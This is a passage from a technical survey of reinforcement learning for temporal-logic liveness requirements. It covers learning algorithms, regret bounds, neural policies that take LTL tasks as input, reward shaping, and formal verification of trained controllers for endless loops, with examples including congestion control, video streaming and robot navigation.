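The same paper gives an algorithm that learns optimal policies for average reward, and hence for any omega-regular requirement. Stage k of the algorithm runs a PAC algorithm for discounted reward with discount factor 1 − 1/k, permitted error 1/k and failure probability 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, less than 1.65, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail. There are only finitely many positional policies, so once the discount factor is high enough and the error small enough, a nearly optimal policy for the discounted reward is exactly optimal for the average reward.

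With probability one, every policy from some stage onwards is therefore optimal, but the user cannot tell when the algorithm has reached that stage. In the earlier choice between tossing and waiting, discounting at stage k favours the toss whenever waiting has less than a 1/(k − 1) chance of success per step. If that chance is 0.001, the discounted objective still ranks the two actions wrongly at stage 1,000. The paper reports no experiments. Its theorem states that the policies themselves become optimal, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe the guarantee as only convergence of values.

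The algorithm relies on discounting because most average-reward methods assume that the environment is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The translated product usually lacks this property. For instance, once the car from the earlier example has visited the petrol station twice, the automaton cannot return to the state for exactly one visit.

Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, remove the assumption without using discounted reward. Their method divides the states into communicating groups and those the agent can only pass through. One learning process estimates the best average reward within each group. Another determines whether the agent should stay in a group for that average or leave through one of its exits. The learned policies are optimal after a finite time with probability one.

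This method requires the transition graph, which shows the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. A designer who has the graph can use the small version of the 2024 reward machine, but can also compute the accepting end components directly, so that the agent only has to learn how to reach them.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* takes this more direct route and identifies the components from samples. It shrinks each maximal end component to a single state and adds a "stay" action, which leads to success if the component contains a state that the agent must keep visiting, and to failure otherwise. In the original environment, "stay" means choosing at random among the actions that keep the agent in the component. The agent then visits every state there infinitely often, so it can no longer earn full reward by idling. Users who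 know no bounds on the environment can rerun the algorithm with more and more samples. With N samples per state and action, the algorithm assumes a transient time of N^(1/4) and allows an error of N^(−1/4), so 10,000 samples give 10 steps and an error of 0.1. As N grows, the shortfall from the best policy tends to zero with probability one.

The paper also shows that separate probabilities for two requirements can hide starvation. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses which of two places to visit, and must visit each infinitely often with probability at least 0.5. It can meet both targets by choosing one place with a single coin toss and always visiting it, but then in every run it never visits the other. Continuing to visit both places satisfies both requirements with probability 1, but the agent needs one bit of memory to alternate or must choose at random each time.

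### Learning in a single run

Many learning methods return the agent to its starting state after each episode. Kazemi and colleagues developed a translation in 2022, and later extended it, for an agent that learns in one unbroken run. They use differential Q-learning, which Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, proved to converge in communicating environments under some further conditions, including that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. After each step, it computes

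δ = R − R̄ + maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A),

where R is the reward, R̄ is the current estimate of the best average reward, and Q(S, A) is the estimated value of taking action A in state S. The next state is S′. The algorithm then adds αδ to Q(S, A) and ηαδ to R̄, where α is the step size and η is a positive constant.

Subtracting R̄ means that each step of delay lowers the value. Suppose each accepting transition on the server gives a reward of 1. Alternating between A and B gives the best average reward, 0.25, so serving A once more while B is due lowers the value by 0.25. Under the sink construction, both actions had the same value.

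Average reward alone does not prevent neglect, though, so a requirement about who must be served has to be written into the reward. Wan and colleagues tested the algorithm on a queue for ten servers, where customers have priorities of 1, 2, 4 or 8 and each completed service earns a reward equal to the customer's priority. Accepting every customer earns about 2.2 per step. The trained controller earned about 2.6, and it could only improve on 2.2 by turning customers away while servers were free.

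### Absolute liveness

Kazemi and colleagues restrict their translation to absolute liveness properties. A property is in this class if adding any finite sequence to the start of a satisfying run gives another satisfying run. GF a, FG a and F b qualify, as does the server's requirement GF a ∧ GF b.

In a communicating environment, the best satisfaction probability for such a property is either 0 or 1. If an attempt can succeed, the agent can return and try again after every failure, and failed attempts do not affect whether the property is satisfied. The gamble from 2018, in which one mistake led to a permanent trap, cannot occur here.

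The obvious reward machine copies the automaton and gives a positive reward for each accepting transition. But even if the environment is communicating, its product with the automaton may not be. Kazemi and colleagues give the example FG a ∨ FG ¬a, which requires the agent to settle either where a holds or where it does not. The automaton must eventually make an irreversible transition to one of these two options, although the agent can still move between both kinds of state. The product is therefore not communicating, and the convergence theorem for differential Q-learning no longer applies.

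Their repair lets the agent reset the automaton to its initial state while the environment continues from its current state. From there, the agent can reach any reachable automaton state again, so the product becomes communicating. A finite number of resets does no harm, because everything before the last one only adds a finite prefix to the run. The method would not work for requirements that early events can violate.

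Resets need a penalty because otherwise an agent that has to keep moving between a and ¬a could commit to a, earn a reward, reset the automaton and repeat forever without settling on either. The size of the penalty needed depends on the environment. Suppose a loop earns 1 per step but forces a reset once in a million steps on average, while a policy that satisfies the requirement earns 0.1 per step. The penalty must then exceed about 900,000 to make the second policy better. The restriction to absolute liveness removes the problem of traps, but rare events still affect how large the penalty must be.

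In experiments on several benchmarks, Kazemi and colleagues found that differential Q-learning with their rewards outperformed methods based on discounting.

They also extend the translation to a lexicographic objective, in which the agent first maximises the satisfaction probability and then, among the policies that achieve that maximum, maximises a separate average reward. No amount of the second reward can therefore justify violating the requirement. But this objective gives B little protection on the server, because the controller can still do more and more jobs for A between jobs for B. An owner who wants B to have a fixed share must specify that separately.

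### Requests that go unanswered

The restriction excludes G(request → F grant), one of the most common liveness requirements. A run with no requests or grants satisfies this formula, but adding a single request at the start makes the run violate it, so the formula is not an absolute liveness property. It is still a liveness property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because a grant can follow any finite history.

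A designer can weaken it to FG(request → F grant), which says that from some point on, every request receives a grant. This version qualifies, but a controller can satisfy it while never granting an early request. The two formulas differ only on runs in which requests eventually stop. If requests keep coming, the weaker formula guarantees infinitely many grants, so a grant also follows every early request.

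The weaker formula is therefore adequate for a server with a permanent queue, if each client has its own formula. It is unsuitable for an emergency button that somebody may press only once, because a controller that never responds still satisfies the formula if nobody presses the button again.

### Regret

Learning in the limit says nothing about how well the agent performs during training. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure this by regret. If v\* is the highest possible satisfaction probability and vₖ is that of the policy in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

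R(K) = (v\* − v₁) + (v\* − v₂) + … + (v\* − v_K).

The algorithm's regret grows roughly in proportion to √K, where K is the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode falls by a factor of about ten when the number of episodes grows a hundredfold. The guarantee holds with a probability the user chooses. It requires a known lower bound on the transition probabilities and the ability to return the agent to its starting state.

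The algorithm first uses the lower bound to learn the transition graph. It then finds the maximal end components of the product and divides them into those to reach and those to avoid. Before each episode, it computes the range of transition probabilities consistent with the data and chooses the policy that would be best under the most favourable of them. Entering a component to avoid sends the agent back to the start. An episode ends when the agent succeeds or a deadline passes, so a policy that wanders without making progress cannot hold up training indefinitely.

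The proof allows very long deadlines. They may reach about 270 billion steps within the first million episodes if δ is 0.1 and the product has 12 states and a smallest transition probability of 0.2, like the grid used to test ω-PAC. In practice, the algorithm computes its deadlines from the data. In grid-world experiments, it converged in fewer episodes than ω-PAC.

Majumdar and colleagues define a maximal end component as accepting only if it contains none of the Rabin automaton's bad states. This definition needs correction for some formulas. Suppose the requirement is FG a and the agent can move freely between a state where a holds and one where it does not. The maximal component contains both states, so the definition rejects it, although the agent could satisfy the requirement by staying in the first state. The usual procedure avoids this by removing a Rabin pair's bad states before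 looking for components.

Low regret also allows a learner to keep failing occasionally forever. A learner whose policy ends in livelock in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and is optimal in all others, has regret of at most √K over K episodes. Palasamudram and colleagues raise this objection and aim to guarantee that every policy the learner produces after some point is optimal.

### Optimal policies for reaching a target

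The results of Palasamudram and colleagues concern reaching a target. The LTL problem also reduces to reaching a target once the agent knows from which states it can satisfy the requirement with certainty.

In stage k of their algorithm, the assumed smallest transition probability, the permitted error and the failure probability are all 2⁻ᵏ. The policy must be exactly optimal once the error is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best positional policies and the assumed transition probability is low enough. For five states, two actions and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/2, their general lower bound on that gap is 2⁻⁵⁰, which the permitted error reaches at stage 50. Across nine benchmarks, however, the median stage at which the policies became optimal was 2. The method needs a simulator it can restart and builds a model of the environment.

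*Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) avoids building a model. Its method covers co-safe formulas, such as F b, for which a finite part of a run is enough to show success. It addresses the false values that can make an undiscounted learner wait forever instead of taking a gamble that succeeds half the time.

The method evaluates one policy at a time. It first estimates a discounted value for each state, which is zero exactly when the policy can never reach the target from there. It fixes the value of these zero-value states at zero, then estimates the undiscounted probability of reaching the target from each of the others. Finally, it changes the policy's action in a state only if another action is strictly better.

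If the current policy is to wait, its discounted value is 0, so the method sets the value of waiting to 0. Gambling has a value of 0.5, so the policy switches to it. At the next evaluation, waiting once and then gambling also has a value of 0.5, and the policy keeps gambling because the two actions are tied. If it switched on ties, it could return to waiting and livelock again.

Xuan and Wang prove that the method stops at an optimal policy after finitely many changes, provided that its estimates are accurate enough. It needs a simulator that can sample any action in any state, and a threshold below which it treats an estimated discounted value as zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, a target that is always reached in exactly 100 steps has a value of about 0.00003. With a higher threshold, the method would treat that target as unreachable, so the user again needs to know something about how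 long success can take. The Q-learning method of Chang and Bansal needs no such threshold, but it requires an environment in which every policy eventually ends the episode.

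## Neural policies trained on liveness tasks and constraints, 2022 to 2026

The convergence proofs described so far assume that the learner keeps a separate value for every state and action. A walking robot with distance sensors is almost never in exactly the same state twice, so it needs a neural network, which estimates the value of a new state from similar ones. Each training update changes the estimates for many states at once, and the theorems for finite tables no longer guarantee that learning converges or ends in an optimal policy.

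Training also becomes harder because an untrained agent rarely takes an accepting transition. If it gets through each of five stages with probability 0.1, it completes a round in about one of 100,000 attempts. Episodes also end after a fixed number of steps, often 1,000, so a policy that enters livelock at step 1,001 collects the same reward in training as one that keeps making progress.

### Liveness as a constraint

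Owners usually want more than liveness. They may also want to save energy or finish as many jobs as possible. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, keep the two kinds of demand apart by treating the formula as a constraint and everything else as a cost. Among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability, they look for one that minimises

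J + λg,

where J is the expected cost before a run settles, g is the long-run cost per step afterwards, and λ sets the balance between them. Both costs count only runs that satisfy the formula. The lexicographic objective of Kazemi and colleagues gives the formula the same priority over an average reward.

One of their examples shows how minimizing cost can conflict with liveness inside an accepting end component. The agent can repeat a short loop of two steps that cost 4 each, or take a longer loop through the accepting state, with steps that cost 7, 7 and 4. The minimum-cost policy stays in the short loop forever and never accepts. But a policy that takes the longer loop with any fixed probability q above zero accepts infinitely often with probability one, at an average cost per step of (8 + 10q)/(2 + q).

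| Probability q of the longer loop | Cost per step | Average steps between acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 4.03 | 201 |
| 0.001 | 4.003 | 2,001 |
| 0 | 4 | Never accepts |

Lowering q always reduces the cost slightly, so no policy is optimal, as with the server that did ever more jobs for A between jobs for B. The algorithm of Voloshin and colleagues allows a small excess cost and returns a policy with a small q. They warn that a robot told to go back and forth between an office and a coffee room may then take exponentially long to complete one round. They suggest writing a time limit into the formula or adding a cost that favours frequent acceptance.

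The algorithm is tabular and needs a simulator that can sample any action in any state, and a lower bound on the transition probabilities. It uses samples to find the accepting end components, plans a low-cost policy within each, and then plans a low-cost route to them. All costs must be above zero. Otherwise the lowest-cost plan could be a livelock in which the agent circles in a zero-cost loop and never reaches an accepting component.

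Voloshin and colleagues tested the algorithm on Pac-Man, where the agent had to eat food and always avoid a ghost, and on a car that had to reach a flag on a hill. The baseline was the Q-learning method of Hasanbeig and colleagues, with and without extra costs to guide it. In Pac-Man, the new algorithm's satisfaction probability approached 1 much faster than either baseline's. About 11 samples per state and action were enough for a good policy there, although the theoretical requirement was about 350 just to find the accepting components. On the hill, the new algorithm's probability also reached 1, while the guided baseline did fairly well and the unguided one failed to learn. Each task required only one good event, so these results provide little evidence about requirements that must be met repeatedly.

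### How heavily to weight the formula

Shah and colleagues took up the same problem in continuous environments with neural networks, in work from 2024 that appeared in a journal in 2025. Their aim is again a policy that earns the most reward among those most likely to satisfy the formula. A learning algorithm needs a single number to maximise, however, so the formula has to enter as a weighted term:

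R + wV,

where R is the ordinary reward, V is a stand-in for the satisfaction probability, such as the eventual-discounting value, and w is the weight.

If the weight w is too small, the agent does best by ignoring the formula. A policy with a V higher by ΔV and a reward lower by ΔR scores better overall only if w exceeds ΔR/ΔV. On the server with γ = 0.9, "always A" has a reward of 10 and a V of 0, while alternating has a reward of 5.03 and a normalised V of 1. With w = 4, "always A" scores 10 and alternating scores 9.03, so starving B is optimal. Alternating scores higher only if w exceeds about 4.97. With γ = 0.99, that threshold rises to about 50 because the rewards add up over more steps.

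For a finite set of policies, a weight is certainly high enough if it exceeds the range of possible rewards divided by the smallest difference in V between the best policies and the rest. The designer rarely knows that difference. If rewards range from 0 to 100 and the difference may be as small as 0.01, the weight must exceed 10,000 to meet this condition. A reward difference of 1 then changes the total by about one part in 10,000, which a neural network may fail to detect.

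No weight protects B from long waits if V ignores delay, as eventual discounting does.

### Replaying experience with a different automaton state

Even a well-chosen weight has no effect until the agent encounters acceptance. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), who proposed eventual discounting, also found a way to learn more from each step of experience, called counterfactual experience replay. Many learning algorithms store past steps and train on them repeatedly. Because the automaton's rules are completely known, the software can take a stored step, change its starting automaton state, and compute the automaton's next state, while leaving the environment's part of the step unchanged.

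Suppose the server has only ever served B. Its automaton stays in *A due*, where finishing a job for B has no effect, so the controller has never taken an accepting transition. Replay relabels the last step of one of these jobs as if it had begun in *B due*. This makes the step an accepting transition, from which the controller can learn what to do once B is due. Replay does not help a server that has only ever served A, because it can change the automaton's state but cannot add an event that the agent has never seen, in this case a finished job for B.

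*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) uses each environment step to generate a transition from every automaton state. The generated transitions follow the true transition probabilities of the product of the environment and the automaton, so tabular Q-learning keeps its guarantee of optimality.

Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024) point out in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, though, that some of the invented states can never occur. If a robot must fetch a key before passing through a locked door, it can never be behind the door with the key still to fetch, so training on that combination is wasted. They still consider replay a very strong method where many automaton states are possible in each place. It also helps after a violation that the automaton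 can never recover from, because the software can relabel the later steps as if the violation had not happened.

### Rewards for partial progress

Another remedy is to reward the agent for progress toward acceptance. Cycle experience replay, by Shah and colleagues, shapes the reward using the cycles in the Büchi automaton that contain an accepting state. On a patrol of five rooms, for example, such a reward can credit the robot for each room instead of only for the full round. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) pursues the related idea of tracking progress through the formula during a run and using it to direct exploration.

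Badly designed progress rewards can cause livelock. If a robot earns 1 whenever it comes near its charging station and loses nothing by leaving, it can collect reward forever by going back and forth without docking. Potential-based shaping, a method from 1999, avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for a step from s to s′. Let Φ be 1 near the station and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.99. Approaching the station adds 0.99. Leaving it on the next step adds −1, which is worth −0.99 after one step of discounting, so the round trip earns nothing. Over an endless run, all the additions together come to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

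Many designers make the potential depend only on the automaton state. Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (*PlatoLTL*, 2026) object that such a potential stays constant until the automaton changes state, so it gives a robot arm no guidance on how to grasp a cube. Their potential also depends on how close the agent is to its next subgoal, measured for instance by the distance between the gripper and the cube.

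For a subgoal with several parts, the usual reward depends on the part the agent is furthest from achieving. When the arm has to hold a cube at a certain position, this reward draws the gripper to a point between the cube and the target, where it may stay without grasping anything. Cloete and colleagues therefore divide such subgoals into two stages. They first reward the arm only for approaching and grasping the cube, then only for moving to the target while holding it.

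They also set the potential to zero at the end of each episode, because the final state's potential would otherwise favour some policies over others. They prove that shaping does not change which policy is best for the underlying reward. But that reward discounts every step, so the best policy for it may be less likely to satisfy the specification than a slower policy.

### Policies that take any formula

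A policy trained on the product of an environment and one formula's automaton cannot follow another formula, because the other automaton's states have different meanings. Since 2021, several groups have trained a single network that receives the task as an input. LTL2Action, an early example, encodes the formula's syntax and rewrites the formula as the agent completes parts of it. It handles only tasks that a finite run can complete.

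*DeepLTL*, by Jackermeier and Abate, extends the approach to endless tasks by reading paths from the automaton. For a robot that must visit blue and green zones infinitely often and never enter a yellow one, it works as follows:

1. Software translates the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and searches it for all paths that lead to a cycle with an accepting state.
2. It turns each path into a sequence of subgoals, each with something to reach and something to avoid. Here, one sequence is "reach blue, avoid yellow", then "reach green, avoid yellow", and so on in a loop.
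3. It cuts the endless sequence off after k visits to an accepting state and feeds it to the network.
4. The network's value function estimates how well the agent can complete each sequence from its present position. The agent follows the best one until the automaton changes state, then chooses again.

The network trains on random sequences of subgoals, one per episode, rather than on the formulas themselves. The agent earns 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid. The sequences grow longer as the agent improves.

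An endless task thus becomes a series of short ones, and the agent keeps going only because it chooses a new sequence after every change of automaton state. PlatoLTL uses k = 2, so its training doesn't account for failures that take longer to appear. In the earlier example of a machine that breaks down after 40 rounds unless the controller repairs it first, training a policy to complete two rounds quickly gives it no incentive to make the repair.

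For requirements such as FG green, the network must also learn when to commit to staying in the green zone. DeepLTL lets it commit only when doing so would not fail immediately.

The 2026 methods mainly change how the network receives the task. DeepLTL lists every combination of labels that completes a subgoal. StructLTL, introduced in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026), replaces these lists with short logical formulas such as "blue and not yellow". Its network also accounts for later subgoals when choosing an action for the current one. PlatoLTL extends StructLTL with numerical parameters, so that the same network can handle "hold the cube at position (x, y, z)" for any position. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* instead attaches meaningful labels to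 the automaton, as a basis for policies that take the task as an input.

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, argue that the network does not need the later subgoals. Their method, GenZ-LTL, gives it only the current one and treats the things to avoid as hard constraints. A network trained on sequences of limited length can fail on longer ones, whereas a single subgoal has the same form however long the task is. However, an agent that ignores later subgoals may take detours or reach a position from which it cannot continue.

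### Results on finite tasks

In Jackermeier and Abate's tests, DeepLTL succeeded in 97–100% of runs in LetterWorld, a grid of letters; 90–98% in ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot moves among coloured zones; and 86–100% in a third environment. Guo and colleagues later compared five methods on some of the same formulas and on harder ones of their own. GCRL-LTL, one of the baselines, plans a path through the automaton with a policy trained on single goals, and RAD-embeddings encodes finite automata. The table gives the average success rates.

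| Method | LetterWorld, DeepLTL's formulas | LetterWorld, harder formulas | ZoneEnv, DeepLTL's formulas | ZoneEnv, harder formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 62% | 24% | 57% | 12% |
| GCRL-LTL | 87% | 65% | 88% | 70% |
| RAD-embeddings | 90% | 82% | 94% | 70% |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 76% | 91% | 87% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 95% | 99% | 98% |

Many of the failures look like livelock. On the harder letter tasks, DeepLTL violated the formula in only 1% of runs, but about 23% ended with neither success nor violation. Successful runs took about 11 steps on average, and the limit was 75, so the agents in the unfinished runs were more likely stuck than slow.

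The way Guo and colleagues ran the policies may have contributed. They always used the network's most probable action, while Jackermeier and Abate sampled actions from the network's probabilities. On a grid where moves are deterministic, an agent that always picks the most probable action will loop forever once it returns to a cell with the same subgoal, whereas sampling can break the loop. This would fit the figures, since DeepLTL's results on its own formulas fell clearly on the grid but hardly at all for the robot, whose position rarely repeats exactly. Neither group tested this explanation.

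Cloete and colleagues used more demanding simulations. With their parameter encoding and shaped rewards, two drones that had to fly to given positions succeeded in 84–96% of runs. A robot arm that had to pick up, turn and place cubes succeeded in 76–97% of runs, even on tasks where training without shaping had almost never succeeded. A four-legged robot among coloured zones already succeeded in more than 94% of runs without shaping, and shaping made little difference.

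### Subgoals that cannot be reached

Guo and colleagues also deliberately produced livelock. They told the robot to avoid yellow until it reached either a magenta zone or a place that was both blue and green. The second option was impossible because the blue and green zones did not overlap, but both of these zones were closer to the robot than the magenta zone. The value functions usually gave the impossible option a higher value, and the baselines then got stuck because they could not abandon a subgoal.

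GenZ-LTL sets a time limit for each subgoal, based on the longest time the trained policy needed for any subgoal, plus a margin. If the agent doesn't reach the subgoal in time, it tries the next best one. Switching is safe because the agent obeyed the avoidance constraints during the failed attempt. If no subgoals are left, the method reports failure, even though a different order of subgoals might have worked.

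The time limit puts a deadline on each attempt at a subgoal, even though the formula has none. This prevents the agent from pursuing an impossible subgoal forever, but it can make the agent abandon a subgoal it would have reached a little later.

### Results on endless tasks

No experiment can run forever, so all three groups counted visits to accepting states in long episodes. For GF blue ∧ GF green, each visit to an accepting state means the robot has been to both zones since the previous one.

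Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with GCRL-LTL on six tasks of this kind. DeepLTL averaged more rounds per episode on every task, with averages from 1.7 to 17.8, compared with 1.3 to 7.2 for GCRL-LTL. For the task with DeepLTL's lowest average, the evidence that it can repeat the task forever is therefore an average of fewer than two rounds per episode.

Guo and colleagues ran episodes ten times as long as those in training, with 750 steps on the grid and 10,000 for the robot. For FG yellow, they counted how many consecutive steps the robot had been in the yellow zone when the episode ended. The table shows the robot's results and gives in brackets the share of runs that entered a forbidden zone.

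| Requirement, besides avoiding forbidden zones | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit blue and green for ever | 55 rounds (7%) | 30 rounds (39%) | 30 rounds (37%) |
| Visit blue, yellow and green for ever | 33 rounds (3%) | 16 rounds (38%) | 15 rounds (40%) |
| Stay in yellow from some time on | 8,136 steps (3%) | 7,337 steps (13%) | 5,584 steps (14%) |

The violation rates cover only the safety part of each formula, and the averages exclude runs that violated it. A robot that stopped making progress without entering a forbidden zone would lower the average number of rounds but not count as a violation.

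In Cloete and colleagues' 2,000-step episodes, the drones averaged roughly 4 to 8 accepting visits with shaping. The arm averaged about 39 visits with shaping and none without it on a task that required it to keep moving a cube between two places. On four of the tasks, the automaton recorded one visit at the first transition whatever the agent did, so an average of 1.0 on those tasks means no progress.

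For requirements such as FG green, the visit count rises by one at every step after the robot commits, as long as it stays in the zone. The four-legged robot averaged between 836 and 876 visits with shaping. In the same arena, it usually finished finite tasks in fewer than 200 steps, so a robot that walked to the zone and stayed there could have made more than 1,800 visits. In many runs, it must have committed late, left the zone or fallen over. The average does not show how often each happened.

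The same ambiguity affects the requirements that call for repeated visits. Suppose one server controller completes a round every 20 steps throughout a 2,000-step episode, and another completes one every 10 steps for 1,000 steps and then starves B. Both score 100, although the second is in livelock. Recording the step of the last acceptance in each run would distinguish the two. It would not detect livelock that begins after the episode ends, which only a proof about the trained policy can rule out.

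## Searching trained networks for endless loops, 2019 to 2026

A test run that reaches the goal confirms F goal, but no finite run can refute it, since the agent may still arrive later. A finite run can neither confirm nor refute GF a because, however long the run, a may occur infinitely often afterwards or never again.

Monitoring a policy after deployment has the same limit. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that check a robot's recorded behaviour against a formula, so that a user can step in when something goes wrong. They can catch a safety violation as it happens, but not a violation of pure liveness. Some monitors also use a model to predict violations, but a prediction of, say, the next hundred steps is still a finite run, so it can't establish a violation of pure liveness either.

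A finite record can prove livelock if the system is deterministic and the record contains its complete state. Once a state recurs with no progress in between, the same steps repeat forever. Checking a deterministic policy for livelock therefore mostly means searching for a loop without progress.

### From graphs to networks

In a small finite system, a program can carry out this search completely. It treats the states as points in a graph and the possible steps as arrows, then follows the arrows from the starting state to look for a cycle with no progress. On the server, the search finds the one-state loop of "always A". It finds no such cycle for the alternating controller, which proves that the controller serves both clients forever. The search takes time polynomial in the size of the graph.

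A neural policy usually has far too many states for this. Aurora, for example, is a learned congestion controller, which decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its network receives 30 numbers, three measurements for each of the last ten sending rates. These numbers vary continuously, but even if each could take only ten values, there would be 10³⁰ possible inputs.

Researchers have instead used verification engines, such as Marabou, that treat the network as a set of equations. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each neuron therefore has two linear cases. The engine uses these cases to search for an input that meets one condition and produces an output that meets another. It either returns such an input or proves that none exists, and the proof covers infinitely many inputs.

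This problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Checking a sequence of decisions is harder, because each action affects the next input. To examine k steps, the software joins k copies of the network and adds constraints that link each copy's input to the previous copy's input and output. If the worst-case time grows as 2ⁿ for one copy with n neurons, it grows as 2ᵏⁿ for k copies.

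### Bounded model checking and k-induction

Bounded model checking uses these copies to search for a violation of limited length. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, formulated the search for liveness as follows. The engine looks for states x₁, …, xₖ such that

- x₁ is a possible starting state,
- each state can follow the one before it,
- none of the states is good, meaning that none of them achieves the required progress,
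- xₖ is equal to one of the earlier states.

A solution is a path into a loop that the system can repeat forever without progress. If there is no solution, the policy has no such path of up to k states, but it may have a longer one.

Some liveness violations contain no loop. For example, a robot that halves its distance to the target at every step never arrives and never repeats a state. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues acknowledge in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021) that bounded model checking cannot detect such cases.

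Proving liveness requires a different query, called *k*-induction, which checks whether any *k* consecutive states, starting from any state, can all lack progress. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) added this method to whiRL, the tool that Eliyahu and colleagues had built. If the engine proves that no such sequence exists, every run makes progress at least once in any *k* consecutive states, so the liveness property holds. If the engine finds one, the result is inconclusive, because progress might follow in the next step. The user can then try a larger *k*.

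On the server, the alternating controller never goes more than three steps without an accepting transition, but the k-induction proof succeeds only at k = 6. k-induction also covers states that the controller never enters, such as (*B1*, *A due*), in which the server is working on a job for B although A is due. From there, the server takes five steps without an accepting transition, because finishing that job does not count while A is due. A designer who first proves that the controller never enters such states can exclude them and use k = 4.

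A successful k-induction proves that the goal is reached within k steps, not just eventually. This makes the method impractical when progress is certain but slow. A robot that moves 5 cm per step needs at least 200 steps to reach a target 10 metres away, so the proof needs at least 200 copies of its network. The usual alternative is a ranking function, a quantity that keeps falling until the goal is reached. Mandal, Newell and colleagues adapted this approach for a spacecraft in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024).

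### Why a loop may never occur in practice

The engine needs a description of how the environment reacts to each action. Nobody can describe the internet exactly, so Eliyahu and colleagues use a description that permits every reaction that can happen and possibly some that cannot. If this description allows no loop, neither does the real network, so a proof that no loop exists remains valid. But a loop that the engine finds may depend on a reaction that cannot happen.

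The starting state can also be unrealistic. Eliyahu and colleagues let Aurora start from any possible input, because a congestion controller should recover from any situation. The engine can therefore find a loop that Aurora might never enter from normal operation. The loop also lasts only while the measurements repeat exactly, and on a real link they fluctuate.

### Congestion control and video streaming

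Kazak and colleagues carried out what they believed was the first formal verification of deep reinforcement learning. One system they studied was Custard, another learned congestion controller. They asked whether Custard, as the only sender on a link, could get stuck at a rate far below the link's capacity.

Their query described an input in which the sending rate has been constant, all data has arrived at the same rate, the delay has not changed, and the network keeps the rate as it is. Custard would then receive the same input at the next step and make the same decision forever. The engine proved in about a minute that no such input exists. It also found none when the query allowed small differences between the sending and receiving rates.

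This rules out only the simplest kind of loop, in which a single state repeats. The query would not detect a controller that stayed below capacity forever while alternately raising and lowering its rate. Eliyahu and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2019 study, searched for longer loops in Aurora. They defined excellent network conditions as no packet loss, a delay within 1% of the minimum and almost no change in delay over the last ten measurements.

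Eliyahu and colleagues also studied Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of each four-second piece of a video. One of Pensieve's inputs is the number of pieces left, which falls at every step, so no state can recur. They therefore searched for k steps in a row without progress instead of a loop. They call the requirement that no such run of steps occurs "bounded liveness". The table shows the results of both studies.

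| Controller | What must eventually happen | Values of k | Result | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custard | The rate changes if it is steady and below capacity | 2 | No loop | About a minute per query |
| Aurora | The rate changes in excellent conditions | Up to 10 | No loop | Seconds |
| Aurora | The rate rises in excellent conditions | 2 | Loop found | Seconds |
| Aurora | The rate falls when packet loss is high and delay is low | Up to 8 | No loop | Seconds to hours |
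| Pensieve | The resolution rises above the lowest when downloads are fast | 2 to 8 | Violated for every k | Seconds to about an hour |
| Pensieve | The resolution drops to the lowest when downloads are slow and the buffer is almost empty | 2 to 8 | No violation | Seconds to about an hour |

In the loop the engine found, Aurora keeps lowering its sending rate in excellent conditions until the rate reaches the minimum and stays there. This satisfies the requirement in the row above, because lowering the rate counts as changing it. The rate is not among Aurora's inputs, so the inputs can repeat while the rate keeps falling.

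Under high packet loss, the engine found an input for which Aurora keeps its rate, which violates the safety requirement to lower it immediately. But it found no loop of up to eight states in which Aurora never lowers its rate, which would violate the liveness requirement. The query for k = 9 was still running after 24 hours.

Pensieve's counterexample for k = 8 is a 36-second video. Every piece after the first arrives at the lowest resolution, although the connection could handle a higher one. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect the reward causes this, because it heavily penalises interruptions in playback and gives too little incentive to use spare capacity.

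Longer training did not help Aurora meet more requirements. When Eliyahu and colleagues checked it after each of seven training episodes, the requirements it met at the end already held after the first, and the others never held.

All these results concern modified controllers. The researchers retrained Aurora and Custard with ReLU neurons because Marabou did not support the original neuron type, and they made Pensieve deterministic. They also warn that deployed versions may include checks that override bad decisions.

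### Robots that turn on the spot

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, used loop search to choose among 780 trained policies for the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. The robot has no map. It receives seven laser distance readings, plus the direction and distance of its target, and can move forward 5 cm or turn 30° left or right. The researchers trained 260 policies with each of three standard algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO) and kept only policies that reached the target in at least 96% of training runs.

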